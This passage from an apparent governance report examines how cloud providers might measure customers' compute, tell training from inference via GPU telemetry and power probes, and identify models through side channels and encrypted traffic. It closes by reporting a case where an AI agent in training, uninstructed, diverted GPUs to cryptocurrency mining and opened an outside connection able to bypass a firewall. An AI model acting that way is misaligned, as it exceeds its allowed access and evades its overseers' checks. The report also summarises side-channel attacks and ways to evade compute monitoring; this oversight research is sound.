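This figure is a ceiling because real software loses time moving data between chips and waiting for other machines, so it never runs at peak speed for long. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) assumes 40% utilization for a large training run. At that rate, the customer would have performed about 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

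The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that bring extra legal duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The customer's ceiling is about a quarter of that. The provider can therefore conclude, without any reading from inside the machines, that nobody carried out a whole training run of that size on this account in these 30 days, regardless of what software they used or how well they hid it.

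The ceiling depends on which peak speed is used. The H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and some developers use 8-bit numbers for part of their training. At the 8-bit peak, the ceiling rises to about 5.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still little more than half the 10²⁵ threshold. The company with eight H100s would need about 40 years to reach the threshold, even at the full 16-bit peak.

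Time also matters, because the threshold applies to a model's total training, not to a month's bill. If the larger customer kept its 1,024 GPUs, it could pass 10²⁵ after about 114 days at peak speed, or 286 days at 40% utilization. Heim and Egan suggest that providers set warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of a threshold. A provider that assumed peak speed would give the 50% warning after 57 days, long before most real training runs had reached that point.

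The total of 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP shows how much computing the customer had available, but not how the customer used it. The customer could have trained one model with all of it, trained ten models with a tenth each, or used it to answer users' questions. The customer may also have used far less, since a company can reserve GPUs and leave them idle.

Power readings can separate busy weeks from idle ones, but Heim and colleagues caution that power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Patel, Gong and colleagues found that an A100, the H100's predecessor, kept drawing about 20 watts above its minimum after it finished answering requests, just because the serving software was still loaded. *MaLV-OS* (2025) found that GPU utilization was on average 27% lower in VMs with passthrough than on physical servers, so a provider that assumed the same utilization for all customers would probably overestimate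 how much work its VM customers had done.

Records of connections between servers are more helpful. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its own data center for inference and 20% for training, but uses all of it for one large training run. On rented machines, a provider might detect such a lie by monitoring which servers connect to each other. If two halves of a cluster exchanged no data for a month, they can't have been training one model together in the usual, tightly linked way. If they did exchange data, the provider can tell that they worked together, but not how many models the customer trained one after another. Job records on a managed cluster could help the provider count them, although a customer can put several runs into one job or split one run across several.

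Even a perfect count of operations might not match the size of a training run, because training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates "model FLOP", the operations the model itself requires, from "hardware FLOP", which include the repeated work. An auditor who overlooked the difference could accuse an honest customer of hiding a third of its computing. The ceiling in the earlier example avoids this problem because repeated operations use peak capacity just as any others do.

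**Computing done elsewhere.** A provider's records cover only its own machines. Ten accounts like the one in the example, each at a different provider, would together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month at 40% utilization. If one developer controlled all ten, each provider would still calculate a ceiling of about a quarter of the threshold. The developer could train without fast links between the providers by spending a month at one, then copying the partly trained model to the next and continuing there.

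Heim and colleagues thought it would be hard in practice to avoid a compute threshold by splitting a workload across providers. They assumed a threshold slightly above the largest existing models, which a developer could avoid only by using more than ten providers with enough capacity. Their argument doesn't apply to the EU's threshold, which leading models have already passed. A developer could stay below it on every account with far fewer and smaller clusters than a frontier model requires.

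When the company with eight GPUs fine-tunes a downloaded model, its provider can count the computation used for fine-tuning, but not the far larger amount used for the original training.

Closing these gaps would require providers to share information about their customers. Heim and Egan propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies compare customer lists and learn only which names they have in common. Avellar and Grunewald propose an information-sharing platform modeled on those that banks use against fraud. Providers would report each large customer's total twice a year. They rate such audits as only moderately effective, because a sophisticated customer could still evade them. The audits also remain a proposal, and as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud.

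## Telling training from inference and from other work

A total of GPU-hours or FLOP doesn't show what kind of work a customer did. Workload classification means inferring the kind of work from metadata or physical signals. Researchers record measurements from GPUs doing known jobs and use them to train a classifier, a small statistical model that tells the jobs apart. They then test it on recordings that weren't used to train it.

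### What training does that inference doesn't

Inference runs only forward passes, in which the model processes a batch of inputs and makes predictions. A training step also starts with a forward pass but adds two more parts. In the backward pass, the software works back through the model and calculates how each weight should change to improve the predictions. An algorithm called the optimizer then updates the weights, and the next batch begins.

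Training's extra steps show up in a GPU's power draw. The forward and backward passes keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while the weight update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so power draw briefly drops. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this dip, which recurs with every update, was the feature that most distinguished training.

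Training a model also takes more GPU memory than running it, because the software has to store the calculated changes to the model's weights and usually records kept by the optimizer. When several GPUs train one model, they exchange results at every step in a regular pattern. GPUs that serve a large model together also exchange data, but in a different pattern.

Some inference looks much like training, though. A language model first reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) explains that the GPU's arithmetic speed limits the reading stage, while its memory speed limits the writing stage. A service that reads long documents and writes short answers therefore uses the GPU in a way that is closer to training than a chatbot that writes long replies does.

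A snapshot of how hard the GPU is working isn't enough to tell training from other work, so a classifier needs to follow the measurements over time. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Customers can shift that energy use in time, but they can't avoid it without giving up the training. This constrains anyone trying to hide a training run, but it doesn't identify one, because the provider can measure the energy but not the amount of text. A server running inference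 on three times as much text can use the same energy.

### Earlier work

The MIT Supercloud is a research computing cluster whose operators have published detailed records of its jobs. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released measurements from 3,430 labeled jobs and invited others to build better classifiers. The data included seven GPU readings: GPU and memory utilization, free and used memory, two temperatures and power draw. The task was to identify which of 26 neural network designs a job was using, based on about a minute of readings.

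The best classifier was right 93% of the time when given a minute of readings from the middle of a job. With the first minute, the best result was about 83%, perhaps because loading and preparing data looks similar for different networks. All the labeled jobs were training jobs, so the experiment couldn't show whether the readings separate training from inference. It did show that seven fairly crude measurements reveal a lot about what a GPU is doing.

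Two years later, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still described classifying workloads from measures such as power consumption as "likely difficult". Its assessment assumed a national government determined to cheat on a treaty, a much tougher opponent than most cloud customers. The paper said classification might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then collect correctly labeled examples from the machines they were monitoring.

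### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari's experiment is the broadest test so far of whether routine GPU readings can distinguish training from everything else. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that NVIDIA's driver software provides without noticeably slowing the GPU: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the data moving in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server.

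They collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-center GPU. Of these, 867 trained models ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights, and 421 of those training runs were deliberately disguised. Another 352 were inference runs, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. Altogether, the runs took about 117 GPU-hours.

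The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers for each, such as the average power draw, how much it varied and whether it repeated at regular intervals. Their classifier was a random forest, which combined the votes of 400 decision trees. They tested it only on windows from runs that were not in its training data.

It labeled 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not training. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (the false-positive rate). Cutting the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. When the researchers left one kind of ordinary workload out of the training data and tested a classifier on it, average accuracy was 97.6%.

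**Moving to other hardware.** A provider would rather not build a new classifier for every GPU model it buys. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate every time. The ninth GPU ran many of the same programs as the others, so this is good evidence that a classifier can work on new hardware, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar software.

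Training a classifier on just one GPU model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the researchers trained on one data-center GPU and tested on another, but often fell below 50% when they trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data-center one. They consider this irrelevant to governance because a regulator could gather examples from many GPUs. A large cloud provider could do the same. On a marketplace where individuals rent out consumer GPUs, the provider would need examples from those too.

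Every experiment ran on a single server with at most eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger training runs to remain distinctive because of the communication they require. They report that their classifier learned to recognize the exchanges between GPUs training a large model together. None of the nine readings measures traffic on the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier presumably detected the effects of that traffic on readings such as power or utilization.

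The researchers also name inference for many users at once and data processing as notable gaps. The first is a serious omission for a cloud provider because a public assistant, like the one in this report's example, serves many users at once, and its load rises and falls with their requests. Nobody knows whether the 3.06% false-positive rate would hold in a data center full of such services.

Detection is less reliable when customers disguise their training. Rahman and Tajdari measured detection rates from 0% to 100% with a classifier trained only on undisguised workloads. When they tested a classifier trained on some kinds of disguise against other kinds, average detection rates ranged from 43% to 100%.

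GPUs also have more detailed internal counters that record what each small program on the chip does. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used 24 of them to check claims about models during inference. Rahman and Tajdari give *Wave*'s accuracy as 87–93%, but also report that collecting the counters adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so one second of work would take 13 to 54 seconds.

The delay comes from Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool for finding out why code is slow. The project's code, published on GitHub as sept-usc's *Wave*, tests whether a model is at least or at most as large as claimed. The lower-bound test needs only two generated tokens, so a provider could perhaps run it as an occasional spot check, but not continuously. Wave doesn't try to tell training from inference, so its accuracy isn't comparable with the 98.2% from the nine driver readings.

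### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current about ten million times a second. The probe needs no software on the rented machine, so a customer who controls the operating system can't switch it off or make it report false numbers.

The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. They ran inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 open-weight language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion weights. They also ran 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including sorting, copying memory and leaving the GPU idle. They ran each job ten times.

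The classifier first decided whether a recording showed AI work and then whether that work was training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that weren't in its training data, while always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Training and inference recordings of the same model used the same batch size and text length, so the classifier couldn't rely on differences in those settings.

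Almost all the signal's power lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and the classifier was still about 95% accurate after the researchers cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 samples a second. Even that rate is far higher than a server's management controller provides.

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings show models reading prompts but never writing answers. This made the test harder in one way, because reading prompts resembles training more than writing answers does. But the recordings omit a large part of what a real assistant does.

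Kimpson, who used the same kind of probe on another H200 setup, tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One had learned only from ordinary recordings, and it labeled 2.4% of prompt-reading windows as training. The other had also learned from disguised training, and it labeled all of them as training. Prompt reading was the only kind of inference in the data both classifiers had learned from, so the second one failed even on inference of a kind it had already been shown.

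The two experiments differed in sampling rate and signal processing, and Kimpson's model was much smaller, with 168 million weights. These differences may explain some of the failure. But a provider would face similar differences whenever it applied a laboratory classifier to its own machines, and it couldn't tell from the published accuracy figure which result to expect.

Kimpson's own method checks the GPU's activity against the work the customer declared, so it doesn't need to recognize training. The monitor learns what the GPU's electrical current looks like during the declared work, then flags anything that looks different. In Kimpson's experiment, the declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training windows without having seen an example of training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the model was writing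 answers.

A flag from this monitor shows only that the GPU is doing something undeclared, not that anyone has trained a model. When the GPU ran non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that went through all the steps of training but discarded every weight update.

The method would suit a customer with a fixed, predictable service. The provider would have to record that service over several days, because when Kimpson used recordings from only one session, the method flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The recordings would also have to cover all the permitted work and nothing else. Most customers rent GPUs so that they can run whatever they like, and a company might well be flagged for replacing its assistant's model.

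### Which signals a real provider could use

The experiments show what someone with access to these signals could learn. Whether a provider can get that access depends largely on who controls the GPU's driver in each form of rental.

| Signal | VM with passthrough GPUs | Bare metal with the customer's own system | Managed cluster | Container on a marketplace host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine driver readings a second (Rahman and Tajdari) | Only with an agent in the customer's VM | Only with an agent on the customer's system | Yes | Host |
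| Profiler counters (Xu and colleagues) | Only if the customer cooperates | Only if the customer cooperates | Possible, but very slow | Host, but very slow |
| Current in the GPU's power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) | Yes, after fitting a probe | Yes, after fitting a probe | Yes, after fitting a probe | Host, after fitting a probe |
| Power draw of the whole server | Yes, but nobody in these studies built a classifier on it | Same as for a VM | Same as for a VM | Host, with suitable hardware |

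Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware, and that nobody can tamper with the readings. Both assumptions are reasonable for a managed cluster, but on a VM with passthrough GPUs, the customer could refuse to install an agent or give it false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say that a monitor facing an opponent with that much control would need tamper-resistant hardware, signed readings and a way to prove that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

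Even on a managed cluster, the provider's existing records may be too sparse. Crusoe records a reading every 60 seconds, so a 30-second window would contain at most one, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had about 30. NVIDIA's tools allow the provider to collect readings more often, but it would have to choose to do so and pay to store them.

On VMs and bare metal, the provider's most accessible physical signal is the whole server's power draw. Rahman and Tajdari compared their GPU power readings on a desktop computer with those from a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, the wall reading rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported, so wall power follows a single GPU quite well. An eight-GPU server's power draw combines eight such signals, possibly from different jobs, and its management controller may report the total only once every few seconds. At that rate,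 a provider would miss most of the dips that Gargiulo and Kulp relied on.

A probe bypasses the customer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp say a regulator using one would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. A cloud provider already has both. The provider would still need a probe for every GPU it wanted to watch, since neither study tested one probe on several GPUs at once. It would also have to find another place to measure the current in the usual eight-GPU training servers, because their GPUs plug into a shared board, while the H200 cards in both studies have their own power cables.

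Monfared and colleagues suggest another approach for GPUs whose readings can't be trusted. A monitor sends the GPU puzzles, such as large matrix multiplications, and times the answers. A GPU busy with other work will answer late. This can show that a GPU is busy without relying on its own counters, but not that it is training a model. The puzzles also use some of the power and computing time that the customer is paying for.

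### Why most flags could be wrong

A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still be wrong about most of the rentals it flags. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 rentals are used for training. With a recall of 98.9%, the classifier flags about 99 of the 100. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it also flags about 303 of the other 9,900. Roughly one in four of the 402 flagged rentals is therefore used for training.

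In Rahman and Tajdari's own tests, 97.4% of flags were right. The example uses the same classifier, but only 1% of its rentals are training, while the error rates from the tests imply that a little over half of the test windows were. The table applies the same error rates to other shares of training.

| Training rentals out of 10,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
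|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

A provider looking for large training runs can make its flags more reliable by first using billing records to exclude rentals with too few GPU-hours for such a run. Suppose this removed 9,000 of the 10,000 rentals but none of the 100 large training runs. One in ten of the remaining rentals would then be a large training run, and about 78% of the flags would be right.

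The classifier produces a probability, so the provider could also require a higher one before flagging anyone. Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud company to set a high threshold to avoid bothering legitimate customers, and a regulator to accept more false alarms to avoid missing a training run. In the original example, the provider would need a false-positive rate of about 1% for half of its flags to be right. For nine in ten to be right, it would need a rate of about 0.11%, and it would probably miss more training as a result.

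The example treats each rental as one decision, but the measured rates are for 30-second windows. A server running all day produces 2,880 non-overlapping windows. At a rate of 3.06%, an honest customer would have about 88 of them flagged every day, so a provider that acted on single windows would accuse everyone.

A provider could try to avoid false flags by acting only when most of the windows over several hours look like training. This would work very well if errors were random, but they probably depend on the customer's workload. A customer whose service mostly reads long documents might look like a training customer all day, every day, while another customer never sets off a flag. The share of honest rentals wrongly flagged could therefore be higher or lower than 3.06%, and measuring it would require tests on whole rentals with real customers' work.

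Kimpson's experiment comes closer to continuous monitoring. The monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows, and it gave one false alarm in about 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, it would give about 82 false alarms for a GPU rented for 30 days. This estimate is very rough because the GPU was idle for most of those hours. The GPU spent only about 29 minutes answering prompts. The monitor gave no false alarms in that time, but the test was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

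Even asking each flagged customer what it was doing would mean questioning about 300 honest customers in the first example. Some might object, and a dishonest customer could lie. The flags are more useful for deciding which accounts' billing and identity records to examine more closely than as grounds for cutting anyone off.

### What the label "training" leaves out

All three of the 2026 experiments put fine-tuning in the same class as other training. The software company with eight GPUs fine-tunes its downloaded model before deploying it, so a perfect classifier would flag it as training. That flag would not interest someone looking for a new frontier model. Fine-tuning is common, so many of the 99 correct flags in the example could be fine-tuning jobs.

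The amount of computing helps distinguish the two. Suppose the earlier customer used 1,024 H100s for a month, and a classifier labeled a fifth of that time as training. If utilization was the same throughout, training used about 2.1 × 10²³ of the customer's 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate usefully adds to the billing record, although the customer could have divided that computing among a hundred fine-tuning jobs.

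A customer might run inference during the day and fine-tune at night, or do both on the same GPU at once. Short windows help when the two alternate. Kimpson inserted stretches of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into a day of inference. The monitor detected all 188 stretches that the recordings captured in full, typically within about three seconds of the first training step. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training if it contains at least one complete weight update, even if most of the window was inference, so adding up these windows would overstate how much of the computing went into training.

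Some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve language models, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the software then adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Writing the answers can take much of the computing, and it is the same kind of work the GPU would do for a paying user. Rahman and Tajdari's list of training runs doesn't include reinforcement learning as a category. A customer could also write the answers and adjust the weights on different servers, in which case a classifier might correctly label one server as inference even though all its output was used for training.

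**Work divided among providers.** Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that providers can detect a training run split among several clouds, as long as each provider can classify the work on its own GPUs. Classification would help because each provider could separate training from the much larger amount of other work before comparing records with the others. But the readings don't identify the model, so two providers that each see a month of training can't tell from the readings whether two customers trained two models or one customer trained a single model in two places.

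*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limiting communication instead of trying to recognize training after the fact. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to everything outside. That connection could carry prompts and answers, which are just text, but would be too slow for the weight changes that distant machines must exchange to train a model together. A cloud provider controls its own network and could impose this limit without reading the traffic. The limit would not stop the 128 chips from training a model among themselves, and it would inconvenience customers with a legitimate reason to move a lot of data.

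## Identifying the model and what it is used for

A provider that has correctly labeled a server's work as inference still doesn't know which model is running or what it is used for. The provider might want to know the model's size (how many weights it has), its architecture (the types of layers, their order and their dimensions) or the exact values of its weights. Someone with the weights can work out the architecture, and someone with the architecture can work out the size, but neither step works in reverse. Many different models have about 70 billion weights, and fine-tuning an open-weight model produces new weights in the same architecture. Even a perfect copy of the weights wouldn't show what the customer uses the model for.

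### Size

The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier download example takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, but only about 35 GB when compressed to 4 bits, which can make its answers slightly worse. Even if a provider knew that a model's weights took up exactly 140 GB, it couldn't tell from that alone whether the model had 70 billion weights at 16 bits or 280 billion at 4 bits.

In practice, the provider's reading covers everything in GPU memory, including the intermediate results that the software keeps for each conversation in progress. Serving software often reserves space for these results as soon as it starts. If the company in the example has eight GPUs with 80 GB each and its software reserves 90% of the total, the reading will be 576 GB whether the model takes up 35 GB or 140 GB. The provider learns only that the weights fit into 576 GB, which allows at most 288 billion weights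 at 16 bits each, or about 1.15 trillion at 4 bits. The model could even exceed that limit somewhat, because some software can keep part of a model in the server's main memory.

A reading taken as the model loads would be more useful, because the weights have to be copied into the GPUs then. The volume of data moving into a GPU is one of the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment. On a managed cluster, the provider might see about 140 GB go in when the service starts. That could be a single 140 GB model or four copies of a 35 GB model, one for each pair of GPUs.

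Power draw is a worse guide. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded GPU power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. Power rose with model size, but also with prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. Once the GPU reached its power limit, extra work made users wait longer without raising the power. A small model with many users can therefore draw as much power as a large one with few. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, also need less computing than their total size suggests.

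### Architecture

Some researchers try to infer a model's architecture from side channels, which are unintended signals, such as power use, timing or radio emissions, that reveal something about a computation. Most of them study attacks, so their observer is an outsider with less access than the provider. In *PAGE404* (2026), Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh spied from another customer's share of the same GPU. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, NDSS, 2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an antenna. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic between a model and its users.

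| Study | Observer | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Another customer on an isolated slice of the same GPU | 20 known language models | 94% right on the same machine, 72% on a second provider's |
| Xiao and colleagues | An antenna up to 6 meters away | No list; 260 architectures new to the classifier | 97.6% right on layer types, 94.0% on the layers' settings |
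| Pouryousef and colleagues | Anyone on the network path | 10 known language models, then 20 | 97.7% right with 10, 92% with 20 |

The *PAGE404* experiments used NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU and automatically moves frequently used data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. A provider can divide the GPU into slices for different customers, but in the setup the researchers studied, all the slices share one driver. Their program had only ordinary user rights and repeatedly timed how long its own data took to move. Another customer's model running on the same GPU delayed these transfers, and the pattern of delays differed from model to model. Random guessing would have identified the model correctly 5% of the time.

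The 72% comes from a harder test, in which Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on a machine at CloudLab, a research cloud, and tried it on one at the commercial provider Lambda with a different driver version. This classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so it would probably be little help in identifying the model behind a service that was already running. NVIDIA told the researchers that it considered the leak too coarse-grained to be a security issue. "Coarse-grained" seems fair, since the classifier can only choose among 20 models and would label any other model as one of them.

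The company in the example rents all eight GPUs, so it has no neighbor who could spy on it this way. But if the provider runs the machine's driver, it can take more direct readings than any neighbor could. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Energon, which used power and temperature readings from NVIDIA's management software to identify a language model's family and design settings. Providers of managed clusters already record such readings, though perhaps less often than the attack needs. NVIDIA responded by recommending that operators switch off the readings on GPUs they divide into slices or use for confidential computing.

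**Reconstruction without a list of known models.** Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on randomly generated architectures, then used it to work out the layers of new ones from the radio signals that a GPU gives off during inference. The classifier assigned 97.6% of moments in the signal to the right type of layer, but a few wrong moments can add or remove a whole layer. On average, correcting the recovered list of layers took edits equal to 14% of the true number of layers.

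Accuracy on layer types was still about 87% at five meters but only 42% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference. A classifier trained on one generation of GPUs and tested on another averaged 70.5%.

All five GPUs were consumer models, and many of the networks were for recognizing images. A large language model often runs on several GPUs, each with its own signal, and Xiao and colleagues leave separating these signals to future work. A provider could put the antenna much closer than an intruder could, but its racks also hold many GPUs side by side. Four image networks rebuilt from the recovered architectures performed almost as well as the originals, but the researchers had to train them again on the original data because the antenna signals did not reveal the weights.

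**Fingerprints in network traffic.** Providers can already observe the encrypted traffic that Pouryousef and colleagues assume their observer can see. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open-weight models, 100 times each, and recorded the sizes and times of the encrypted packets. Models usually send an answer in pieces while they are still producing the rest. The size and timing of these pieces depend on the model's speed, vocabulary and typical phrasing.

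Two of the models had the same 14-billion-weight architecture, but one had received extra training in scientific reasoning. The classifier recognized them 100% and 96.7% of the time. In most of its mistakes, it confused two models with different architectures. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint depends on the whole serving system, so a match isn't evidence of the architecture alone. The same model might well have a different fingerprint with other serving software.

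A provider can't reliably identify a model from the totals it meters for billing. Total traffic volume and direction identified the right model only 30% of the time, compared with 94% for measurements of packet bursts. To measure bursts, the provider would have to log individual packets, and it would need sample recordings of every model it wanted to recognize. Rewording the prompts cut accuracy by 24%. The company in the example has further protection, probably unplanned, because nobody else has a recording of its fine-tuned model.

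### The exact weights

Side-channel attacks are far from recovering all the weights of a language model. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer network by holding a probe directly over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer. From one meter away and through glass, they also measured a consumer GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. For this test, they assumed the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top of these candidates.

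The researchers describe the long-distance attack as a proof of concept that isn't yet practical, and say full extraction is a challenge even at close range. But they point out that many customers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An attacker who knew the public model would need to extract only the additional weights.

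A provider that runs an ordinary VM on its own hypervisor can copy the VM's memory, so it doesn't need an antenna. It could compare that memory with the published weights of well-known models, much as Google's scanner compares memory with fingerprints of mining software. A long exact match would be close to conclusive. Fine-tuning that changed every weight would prevent an exact match, but the new values would usually be close to the old ones, so a numerical comparison could still show which public model the customer had started from. Both comparisons involve reading the customer's content, which is subject to contractual limits. The provider could avoid this if the customer chose to prove the model's identity.

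### What metadata reveals about prompts

Metadata from a language model can reveal the content of its answers, but the contracts described earlier restrict metadata less than content, presumably because it seems less sensitive. Encryption leaves byte counts visible, and these show the approximate length of each piece of an answer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%.

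*Whisper Leak*, by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether an observer could identify conversations about a single topic. They asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers. They projected that, with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering, an observer could find 5–20% of the target conversations for 17 of the models, with almost no false alarms. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, possibly because they send more words at a time.

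*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed both the prompts and the answers. In tests on medical and legal assistants, it recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, despite the defenses already in place. The paper counts a reconstruction as successful if it is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so the results are far from exact transcripts. The attacker must first hold and record many sample conversations with the same assistant. A provider could do this with a customer's public assistant, but less easily with a tool that only the customer's employees can use.

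Timing and power measurements have revealed less so far. When a small model handled one request at a time, Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimated how many tokens it had processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Fu and colleagues tried to infer personal information from the power used by models that compress earlier parts of a conversation into a fixed block of numbers, which then affects how they process later requests. They used an ordinary user account that could read a whole GPU's power draw but no prompts or answers. From the power readings, they estimated the ages of 60 fictional people whose earlier text the model had processed. Their average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age every time.

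That is a modest improvement. The observer needed more than five minutes of specially arranged requests for each person, so a routine power log would not be enough.

Traffic is a greater concern because McDonald and Bar Or inferred topics from the same kind of data as the packet logs that would help a provider recognize the model. A provider that kept such logs only to check which models its customers run would also be storing clues to what users had asked.

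Customers can add random padding to each piece of an answer or send several words at once. McDonald and Bar Or found that such measures reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues found full defenses in only one of the seven common setups they examined. On a rented server, the customer runs the serving software and is therefore responsible for adding these defenses.

### Same weights, different purposes

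Two customers could rent identical servers and run the same unmodified open-weight model, one to sell tutoring and the other to write messages to fraud victims. If their telemetry were also identical, with the same power draw, memory use, and traffic at the same times of day, the provider could not use it to tell which customer was the fraudster, even if it knew the model's exact weights. The provider would need to see the prompts and outputs, or hear from someone who knew what the customer was doing with the model.

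Real customers may not match this closely. Tutoring might peak after school, and the fraudster's prompts might produce a different pattern of packets. But timing is weak evidence, because many honest businesses are also busy at odd hours. If the packets do reveal something about the prompts, the provider has learned what the model is used for by partly reconstructing the content.

Pouryousef and colleagues used only the traffic of the answers to sort prompts into six categories, including summarization, code generation and adversarial requests, which try to make a model misbehave. Their classifiers were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They trained a separate classifier for each model, so an observer would have to identify the model first.

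The classifiers recognized about 71% of the adversarial requests in a test set where one prompt in six was adversarial. If only one prompt in a hundred were adversarial and the error rates stayed the same, about one in eleven flagged prompts would be adversarial. The researchers also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on, with about 85% accuracy, but the label "coding" would not distinguish a payroll program from malware.

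The topic of a prompt can also mislead about what a model is used for. A law student and a money launderer may both ask whether money laundering is ever legal. Even the full text of a prompt can mislead, since a teacher might request a sample scam email to show pupils what to look out for, and a fraudster might request exactly the same email to send to victims.

### How harmful use comes to light

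The people who receive such an email may be the first to notice that something is wrong. If one of them complains, the email's headers may contain the IP address of the server that sent it, and the company that owns the address can look up which customer was using it at the time. This works only if the fraudster sends the emails from the rented machine. If another company's mail service delivers them, the complaint goes to that service, and the GPU provider may never hear of it.

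Providers can also use threat intelligence, information about attackers' methods and infrastructure that security companies and authorities collect and share. A connection from a customer's server to an unfamiliar address means little until a security company reports that criminals use that address to control hacked computers. The provider can then search its existing connection logs for other customers who contacted the address, without opening anyone's files. In the Microsoft case, journalists supplied the information about purpose that Microsoft lacked, and Microsoft's own records helped it check their account.

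A provider's network equipment sometimes detects suspicious traffic from AI workloads. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes a case from the training of ROME, an AI agent that can use tools and run code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

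The team first suspected a wrong setting or a break-in from outside. When the violations recurred at irregular intervals, it compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system measurements and its records of the agent's training. The suspicious traffic had occurred while the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the training GPUs to mining cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. It had not been instructed to do either. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported the case in March.

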